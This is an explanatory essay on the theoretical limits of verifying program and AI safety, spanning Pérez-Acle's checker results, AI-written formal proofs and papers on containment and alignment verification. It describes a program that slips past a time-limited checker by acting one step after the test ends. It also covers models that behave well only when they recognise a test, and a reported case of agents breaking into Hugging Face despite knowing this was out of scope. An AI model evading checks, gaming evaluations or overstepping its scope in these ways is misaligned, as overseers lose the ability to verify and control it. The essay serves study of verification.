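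### What a finite record can settle

Pérez-Acle also determined exactly which rules about visible behaviour have certificates. A record is a finite list of what a program visibly did on finitely many inputs. A class of programs is confirmable exactly when a computer can list a set of records such that a program belongs to the class if and only if its behaviour contains one of them.

A class fails this test if a program can leave it by doing more, as when a program that has kept the safe closed so far opens it. It also fails if no finite record is enough to put a program into the class, as with the class of programs that answer every customer.

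If a rule about visible behaviour allows some programs and forbids others, at least one of those two groups always lacks certificates. The silent program, which runs forever and never does anything visible, must belong to one group. Membership in that group can't be confirmed, because a program that has done nothing visible so far may still do something that puts it in the other group.

He advises anyone writing rules to state a duty as something the program visibly does, such as "publishes a signed attestation before acting" or "calls the audit hook on input 0". Once that has happened, nothing the program does later can undo it.

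Replacing a prohibition with a visible duty seems useful in fewer cases than one would like. A program can publish a required attestation and then open the safe it was forbidden to open, so the replacement works only if performing the duty provides the protection. A duty that covers every input, such as "logs every application it handles", can't be confirmed either, because a record covers only finitely many applications.

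### The program that every rulebook misses

A gatekeeper with sound rules must leave some safe programs uncertified, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write one. The program searches for a certificate that the gatekeeper would accept as proof that the program itself is safe. If it finds one, it opens the safe, which is the unsafe act. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so the gatekeeper would have certified an unsafe program. Because the rules are sound, no such certificate exists. The search therefore never ends and the safe stays closed, so the program is safe but uncertified.

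The program is longer than the gatekeeper's own checker by only a small amount of code. When Pérez-Acle built it for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the extra code was under 950 characters each time. The gatekeeper could add the program to its list of approved programs, but the new set of rules would miss another program.

### A time limit

Most systems limit how long a program may run. Whether a program opens the safe within T steps is decidable, because the gatekeeper can run it for T steps and watch. This leaves the question of whether a checker could answer sooner by reading the code.

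No checker can judge every program correctly in much less time than the program's limit of T steps. Suppose a program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts, opening the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and doing nothing if it is "forbidden". Any verdict that arrives in time for the program to act on it is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore run until the program reaches its limit, which takes T steps, up to a constant factor.

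With a limit of 1,024 steps, a checker that simulates only the first 512 finds no violation, because the program is still running its own copy of the checker. The checker permits the program, which opens the safe at step 515. A checker that simulates all 1,024 steps is right to permit the program, because the program reaches the limit before its copy of the checker finishes. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers with eight limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated every step was always right. The other seven, including one that searched the text for the forbidden command and one that flipped a coin, were wrong every time about the program that ran a copy of them.

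As with the controller that runs in a loop, a limit written in binary is short, so checking can take time exponential in the length of the input. Checking a program with limited memory can also take exponential time. A program with 100 bits of memory has at most 2¹⁰⁰ states, so it must eventually stop or repeat a state. Its safety is therefore decidable in principle, but checking it takes about 10³⁰ steps in the worst case.

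A requirement that every program eventually finish helps less than a time limit. For example, a program could take a number n as input, search for a solution to a puzzle for n steps, then output 1 if it has found one and 0 otherwise. It finishes on every input, but no algorithm can decide in general whether such a program always outputs 0.

In the worst case, then, an exact check takes about as long as running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden act if it occurs. A check that is faster on every program must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. But this compares one check with one run on a known input. If the bank plans to run a program on a million different applications, one proof covering them all may take less work than monitoring every run.

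### Random programs

The programs in these proofs are designed to cause problems. To find out how often such problems arise by chance, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Of these, 1.6 per cent were unsafe. He then ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if nothing forbidden had happened.

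An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but 30.2 per cent of those with 24. For the 24-instruction programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. A 64-step test missed only two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. At every program length, half of the unsafe programs had broken the rule by step 6.

The difficulty therefore comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones, but writing an adversarial program takes almost no skill. To get past the gatekeeper, an assistant would only have to guess the length of the test. For example, on Pérez-Acle's machine, a program that counts down from 63 before opening the safe opens it at step 129, one step after the 128-step test ends.

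Random instructions are also a poor model of real software. A payroll program that does its main work on the last day of the month has a legitimate reason for the delay, but a short test would reveal little of what it does. The counts also exclude programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle couldn't determine, which could include some that break the rule only after a very long time.

Running the confidentiality test for more steps never removed one kind of error. The test runs the program once with each memo and compares what it has published after a fixed number of steps. Some programs publish the same endless report with either memo but at different speeds, so one copy is always ahead of the other. Even with 4,096 steps, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of compliant programs for this reason, depending on program length. It made no mistakes on compliant programs when both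 runs finished within the limit.

### Separators

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly. The bank may have to admit certain programs, such as the standard reports its staff need every day, but be free to refuse other safe ones. It then needs a separator, a checkable set that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Pérez-Acle proved that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet both requirements exactly when a decidable separator exists. If the gatekeeper is allowed to never reach a verdict on some programs, a confirmable separator is enough.

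Whether a separator exists depends on which programs the bank must admit. If it must admit every safe program, the separator has to be the set of safe programs itself, which the earlier results rule out. But if it only has to admit programs built from a fixed template that contains no command for sending data, it can decide by inspecting the program's text.

Simple separators can reject a large share of safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on all machines of a certain kind with three to five states. The simplest check for the safety rule accepts a machine only if the forbidden act appears nowhere in it, even in states it never reaches. This check rejected 28 per cent of the safe machines with three states and 53 per cent of those with five. For confidentiality, the simplest check accepts only machines that publish nothing, and it rejected 65 per cent of the compliant machines with three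 states and 89 per cent of those with five. An exact check is possible for machines this small, so these wrongful rejections result from the crudeness of the checks, not from undecidability.

Several systems in wide use accept a loss of this kind:

| Mechanism | What it lets through | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| eBPF verifier, which checks small programs that extend the Linux kernel | Programs it can prove safe | Some safe programs |
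| Gas limit on the Ethereum blockchain | Any transaction, up to a fixed amount of computation | Computations that need more |
| Proof-carrying code | Programs that arrive with a valid proof of safety | Safe programs that come without a proof |

Unlike the other two mechanisms, the gas limit changes the rule instead of selecting programs. It replaces "every transaction eventually finishes" with "every transaction finishes or stops at its limit", which the system can enforce by counting.

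A bank could also train a model to recognise unsafe code. Such a model is fast, but for some programs it must either be wrong or give no answer. One example is a program that runs the model on its own code and then does the opposite of what the model predicts.

### Proofs written by AI

With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies the program has to find the proof, and the gatekeeper only has to check it. For most software this was impractical because finding the proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that this has changed. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, and in the process found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

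Anthropic and Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned the expected result of each test into a statement about every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement is that the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. The work took a few weeks.

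Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Nobody has to read them, because the core of the proof checker Rocq checked them mechanically. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models well for this reason. If a model makes up nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The gatekeeper therefore has to trust the checker, which is small, but not the AI.

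Other teams have used AI in similar ways. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes translating cryptographic code in actual use into the language of the proof checker Lean, where AI provers complete the proofs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that experts and AI models produced together about a complete program for x86, the instruction set of most PCs. Because the proof is about the machine code, a bug in the compiler can't invalidate it.

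None of this contradicts Pérez-Acle's theorem, which is about certifying every safe program. People wrote the 123 libraries to do a job and usually had reasons for thinking the code would work, which a proof spells out in full. AI makes it much easier to find a proof that exists, but the theorem is about safe programs for which the gatekeeper's rules contain no proof. The limits on input size and memory also make the no-crash property decidable in principle. The obstacle was the amount of work, and the time-limit theorem shows only that some programs require a huge amount, not that these libraries do.

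Anthropic and Theorem also had two freedoms that Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper lacks. They could leave a program unproved, and Claude found no proof for some targets. They could also change the code, and Claude patched some of the bugs it found. An assistant that writes programs for the bank can also change the code. If it can't prove that a program is safe, it can write a more transparent one that does the same job. The bank needs only one provably safe program for each job, so a separator that rejects most safe programs may limit the bank very little.

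No AI will ever certify a program that searches for a Rocq proof that the program itself never opens the safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. If Rocq is free of contradictions, no such proof exists. Somebody who trusts Rocq can see that the program is safe and could prove it in a stronger system, but a similar program could be written for that system. In practice, the bank can refuse all such programs without losing anything useful.

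In practice, a proof is also limited to what its specification and its model of the computer include. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a developer at Anthropic who had a model formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't show that the code is correct. They write that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is now deciding what to prove and under which assumptions.

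The proofs for the 123 libraries cover only the 239 entry points that the tests use, and they assume a single-threaded program on a modelled RISC-V processor, with a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. The property is also modest, since an image library that turned every photograph into a black square would satisfy it if the library never crashed and no test asserted anything about the picture.

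## "The model is aligned" as a specification

The no-crash property that Claude proved for 123 libraries fits into a statement that a proof checker can read. Many people want much more of an AI model: that it is aligned, meaning that it acts in accordance with human intentions or values. Several researchers have argued that nobody can verify this in general. Their arguments involve three separate obstacles:

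- Nobody has an agreed formal statement of what alignment is.
- With such a statement, checking a model against it might be impossible or take too long.
- A finite set of tests can't distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well only in the tests.

The arguments about checking are the oldest, and they start by supposing that somebody has already written the formal statement.

### From the halting problem to containment

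Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, consider a program that lets a superintelligent machine act exactly when this won't harm humans. They prove that no such program exists, using the "solve this puzzle, then open the safe" construction with harm to humans in place of the safe. To apply this to a real AI system, one needs four premises:

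- Universality: the system can run any program on any input.
- Access: it can perform a harmful act after any computation.
- No limits: nothing bounds its time or memory.
- Exactness: the containment program must stop every harmful run and no harmless one.

Universality is a reasonable assumption for an agent that writes and runs code, but it doesn't imply access. A system that can run arbitrary programs in a sandbox with no connection to anything harmful is universal and still safe on every input.

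The exactness premise matters most. Without it, the title's claim fails, because a program that blocks everything would contain a superintelligence perfectly. Alfonseca and colleagues object that complete isolation would give up the benefits of superintelligence. But many options lie between blocking everything and blocking only harmful runs, and the theorem doesn't show how much usefulness would be lost with them.

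They also reject formal verification of restricted programs, because they think problems such as epidemics and climate change need unrestricted ones. To show how hard even tiny programs can be, they discuss Turing machines with five states. The longest-running one known to halt takes 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others were still unresolved when they wrote. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of them with a proof checked in Coq (now called Rocq). People can therefore settle every case they care about even when no algorithm settles all cases. But the proof came 35 years after the discovery of the record machine, even though these programs have only five states.

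### Finite machines

A deployed network has fixed precision and a limited context window, so the premise that nothing limits time or memory is false for it. An agent can get around the window by writing notes to files and reading them later, so the limit has to cover the whole system's memory. If that memory is limited, every question about the system's behaviour is decidable in principle.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that this doesn't help. For unlimited systems, he relies on Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from them. Some of these statements may be about the safety of AI systems. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026)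 reaches a similar conclusion about compliant cases whose shortest description is too long for a given verifier. But a designer, like the bank with its programs, needs only one system that comes with a proof.

For finite systems, Gumbau Mezquita uses Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences true in every finite structure. He concludes that nobody can certify an AI system across all possible finite hardware configurations. However, he accepts that safety on one fixed configuration is decidable, and developers deploy their systems on particular machines. Even a guarantee for every size may be possible, because the theorem rules out a method for all sentences but still allows proofs of particular ones. The vancomycin proof, for example, covers any number of doses.

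His argument about cost is stronger. Checking a fixed finite system can be PSPACE-hard, so limiting memory doesn't make verification practical. He slightly overstates the cost when he writes that some specifications need exponential time if P and PSPACE differ, because that assumption rules out only polynomial time.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

A certificate for today's system might not apply after the system modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita models a modification as a computable function that turns each program into its successor. He assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the old program's behaviour, and that the modification makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under these assumptions, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe.

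From this he infers that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and decide whether its successor will be safe too. If so, only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour could have a lasting certificate. The inference fails because the theorem covers all programs, while the conclusion is only about those known to be safe. In his own example, a "safe" program is one that answers every input, and the modification removes every answer except the one to input 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them.

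Other modifications do make the question undecidable. Suppose the new version first searches for an input to which the old version answers 0, and starts answering only after it finds one. Even if we know that the old version answers every input, no algorithm can decide in general whether the new version will ever answer.

A developer can avoid such cases by installing a new version only if it comes with a proof of safety. The system can keep changing, but it may have to forgo improvements that nobody can prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by another AI leads to an infinite regress, because any supervisor capable enough would need its own supervisor. But if the system has to supply proofs, the supervisor can be a simple checker, as Rocq was for Claude.

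### Building systems that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) agree that no program can check arbitrary AI systems for alignment. They propose starting from a finite set of models and operations already proved aligned, and combining them only in ways that preserve alignment. They also require that the system always halt. A feedforward network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations. An agent that calls a language model in a loop might run forever, so a counter should end the loop after a fixed number of steps.

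The proposal assumes a judge function, a program that reads an input and an output and correctly decides whether the output is aligned. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining this function is the main practical difficulty. They also need combinations of aligned components to be aligned. Halting has this property, since two halting programs run one after the other still halt, but alignment may not. Suppose one component looks up customer records for staff, and another emails any text it receives to a given address. Each may be acceptable alone, but together they can send out customer data.

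Even when a system always halts, halting makes alignment decidable only if the inputs are limited, as the program that works on a puzzle for n steps shows. If inputs have at most L bits, alignment can be checked by running the system on all of them and applying the judge function to each output. Melo and colleagues call alignment "decidable, though intractable" in this case. Their proposal therefore avoids undecidability, but trying every input is still as hopeless as trying every text that fits in a transformer's context window.

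A variant that takes less computation is a gate, which runs the judge function once on each output and replaces rejected outputs with a fixed acceptable answer. It provides exactly the same guarantee as the judge function, and a judge that looks at one output at a time can miss harm that builds up over several.

Melo and colleagues also suggest a reward that falls exponentially with running time, so that stopping eventually becomes the best choice. This guarantees halting only if the system pursues that reward. They set out to verify whether a system pursues the objective its designers gave it, so they can't assume that it does, and a counter is safer.

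### The cost of a strict requirement

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) measures more precisely how hard it is to check safety. It represents an AI system as a policy that maps each input to an output, and a harm function gives each output a number, with 0 for a safe one. A policy is perfectly safe if the harm is 0 for every input. Yao shows that checking this is co-NP-complete, by a reduction from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true under every assignment of truth values to its variables. The reduction turns a formula into a policy that reads an assignment and does harm exactly when the formula is false under that assignment.

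If a program can recognise harm quickly, perfect safety ("never does harm") is a rule of the form "for all inputs", at the same level as the bank's range rule. It seems much more expressive only because the harm function contains everything that people find hard to define.

Yao writes that the result also holds with a small tolerance for failures. But his theorem requires the tolerance to be smaller than the smallest possible failure rate above zero, so it doesn't allow any failures. If the tolerance is one in a billion, the theorem applies to 29-bit inputs, because one failure among the 537 million possible inputs exceeds the tolerance. But a computer can try all of those inputs. With 30 bits, the theorem no longer applies, because one failing input is within the tolerance.

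He nevertheless concludes that a limit of one in a billion is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. His theorem does not support this conclusion, because the tolerances it covers shrink as the input gets longer, whereas this limit is fixed. About three billion random inputs without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a billion. The inputs would have to be representative of actual use, which is a serious difficulty but not one of computational complexity.

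Yao also answers the objection that worst-case results are too pessimistic. He argues that a capable system with the wrong goals would look for edge cases, which turns every deployment into a worst case. That is a good reason to require safety on every input, but a search for a network's weaknesses doesn't make the network harder to verify, because the time a verifier needs depends on the network itself. Yao's reply is stronger when whoever produces the network wants it to be hard to check, as with a planted backdoor. An AI system that trains its successor could be another such case.

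### What should the model be aligned with?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment has no formal statement and that no single fixed one could be adequate. People disagree about values, and their behaviour reveals only part of what they want. Their values also change, partly through contact with AI systems, so a model may help change the standard by which people later judge it.

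Judging a model by the consequences of its actions doesn't solve this. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. A new pathogen later turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, which makes the same knowledge dangerous. Whether the help was aligned would then depend on a fact nobody knew at the time. He recommends fixing the standard in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known when they acted.

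Yao claims that a definition is impossible for a more basic reason. He argues that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour, but that making a model safe would require examples that cover all of those rules. This doesn't seem to follow, because a specification can be short even when nobody can list the behaviour that satisfies it. The rules of chess define checkmate in a few lines, but nobody can write down all the good moves. It is unclear whether "harm" has a similarly short definition, but Yao's argument doesn't show that it has none.

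Großmann next claims that alignment isn't solvable even with a fixed standard. He cites Alfonseca and colleagues, Yao, hardness results for ReLU networks and transformers, and failures of monitoring and training. The best objection is that the hardness results rule out a general method for all systems but don't rule out a guarantee for a system designed to be checkable. Großmann accepts this for narrow tasks under restricted conditions, but his claim is about guarantees across open-ended conditions of use.

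He argues that approximate alignment isn't enough because rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million requests and handles a billion requests a day will fail a thousand times a day. This is a strong argument for demanding lower failure rates and limiting the damage each failure can do, but it doesn't show that an acceptable rate is unattainable.

Finally, Großmann claims that aligned models wouldn't be enough, because they can still cause harm as a group or through their effects on institutions. He acknowledges that none of the experiments he cites on groups of agents established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. A defender of alignment could also widen the specification to cover effects on other agents and institutions. Großmann answers that this only moves the problem of defining alignment to a higher level, where it is even harder.

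### What finite tests leave open

Developers usually test a model's behaviour instead of trying to prove anything about it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, illustrates the weakness of testing with agents that have to cross a grid containing lava and a bridge. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in actual use. Two different agents pass every test. One always avoids the lava, while the other follows the safe path when it detects many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut.

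Santos-Grueiro proves that if two hypotheses about a model predict the same behaviour in all the tests and different behaviour elsewhere, the tests can't determine which is true. This follows almost immediately from the assumptions, and it holds even for a model that can't recognise a test. The problem is worse when the model can recognise tests, because a developer then learns little from more tests of the same kind. He also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit.

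He also derives a bound on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any kind of action, and I is how much information the model's observations carry about whether it is in a test. If I is 0.005, measured with natural logarithms, no probability can differ by more than 0.1. Developers can therefore make tests more informative by making them resemble real use. But the bound gives little protection against a rare trigger. A phrase that appears in one real conversation in a million and never in a test adds almost nothing to I, and a model could still do something terrible whenever the phrase appears.

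Some evidence suggests that test recognition affects results on real benchmarks. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests. On this view, a score of 99.9 per cent is less informative than the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed. A claim that survives serious attempts to break the model deserves more confidence, but the possibility that Santos-Grueiro describes remains.

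His theorem limits only tests of behaviour. A verifier with access to the weights can distinguish two networks that pass the same tests, because it can reason about inputs that nobody has tried. The verifier still needs a formal rule and enough time to check the network against it.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want advanced AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Their approach has three components:

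- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The vancomycin controller is a small example. Its world model describes how the drug builds up in the blood, its specification is a limit on the concentration, and a proof connects the two. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to do something similar for far more general systems. They would sometimes accept an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as the computation continues, instead of a proof that harm is impossible. Because a sound bound may be loose, the hardness results for exact verification don't rule out the approach.

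The paper's example of a specification is that an AI system never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. This needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Theoretical proposals for both exist, but the paper concedes that neither is easy to formalise in general. It suggests using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, and letting society decide what risks are acceptable.

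The world model may be even harder to build. For the bank's chatbot, it would have to predict what customers do after reading the advice. Großmann objects that a guarantee is only as good as the world model, and that an accurate model of an open and changing environment is a lot to assume. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a cautious model that allows for more outcomes than will occur. That makes the guarantee more reliable, but if the model allows for too many outcomes, the verifier can't approve any useful action.

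Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that advanced AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that the programme had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

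In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, reported in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million had moved from that plan to tools for modelling and proof. She also thought a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One of Dalrymple's proposed demonstrations was a formally verified firewall, which has a much clearer specification than an aligned model.

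Like Tolmach and Klaus, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. The programme therefore also supports research on how people with conflicting preferences could agree on acceptable risks.

### Specifications in ordinary language

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe in ordinary English, without formal definitions, how a model should behave. The Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them, while the constitution combines a few absolute prohibitions with broader principles and the reasons for them. Documents like these can express almost any requirement, including "don't give dangerous advice".

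Developers use such principles in training, for example by having a model criticise and revise its own answers. Melo and colleagues point out that this kind of training doesn't provide provable guarantees of alignment. Pérez-Acle notes that a short constitution can still be useful despite his impossibility theorems, because they concern a guarantee for every case, not better behaviour in most cases.

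A document works as a specification only if different readers reach the same verdict about the same answer. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) tested twelve models from four companies on scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate principles. The models' responses diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios. Strong disagreement often pointed to a contradiction or ambiguity in the published documents. Since the researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, the number doesn't show how often ordinary requests cause such disagreement.

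*SpecEval*, by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), checks models against their developers' documents, using the developers' own models as judges. It found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements about behaviour. The test is fairly lenient, because a company's models might share an interpretation of the company's rules.

Interpretation may also depend on whether a model works alone. Großmann describes a 2026 experiment by Shen and colleagues on models trained to follow Claude's constitution. Organisations of several agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents, but their solutions followed the constitution's ethical principles less well.

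Even a model that interprets a rule correctly may not follow it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of them noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", according to an investigation that Großmann quotes. It continued because the task seemed impossible and other agents were doing the same, so a clearer document would not have stopped it.

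A developer could remove the disagreement between readers by making one model the official judge. The rule would then include all of the judge's mistakes, as it does when a second model labels the chatbot's answers as dangerous or harmless. It makes sense for the bank to move rules with a clear meaning, such as a cap on payments, out of the document and into a gate. For less clear rules, such as the ban on dangerous advice, the bank could have several people and models judge the same sample of answers, then rewrite the passages of the document on which they disagree.
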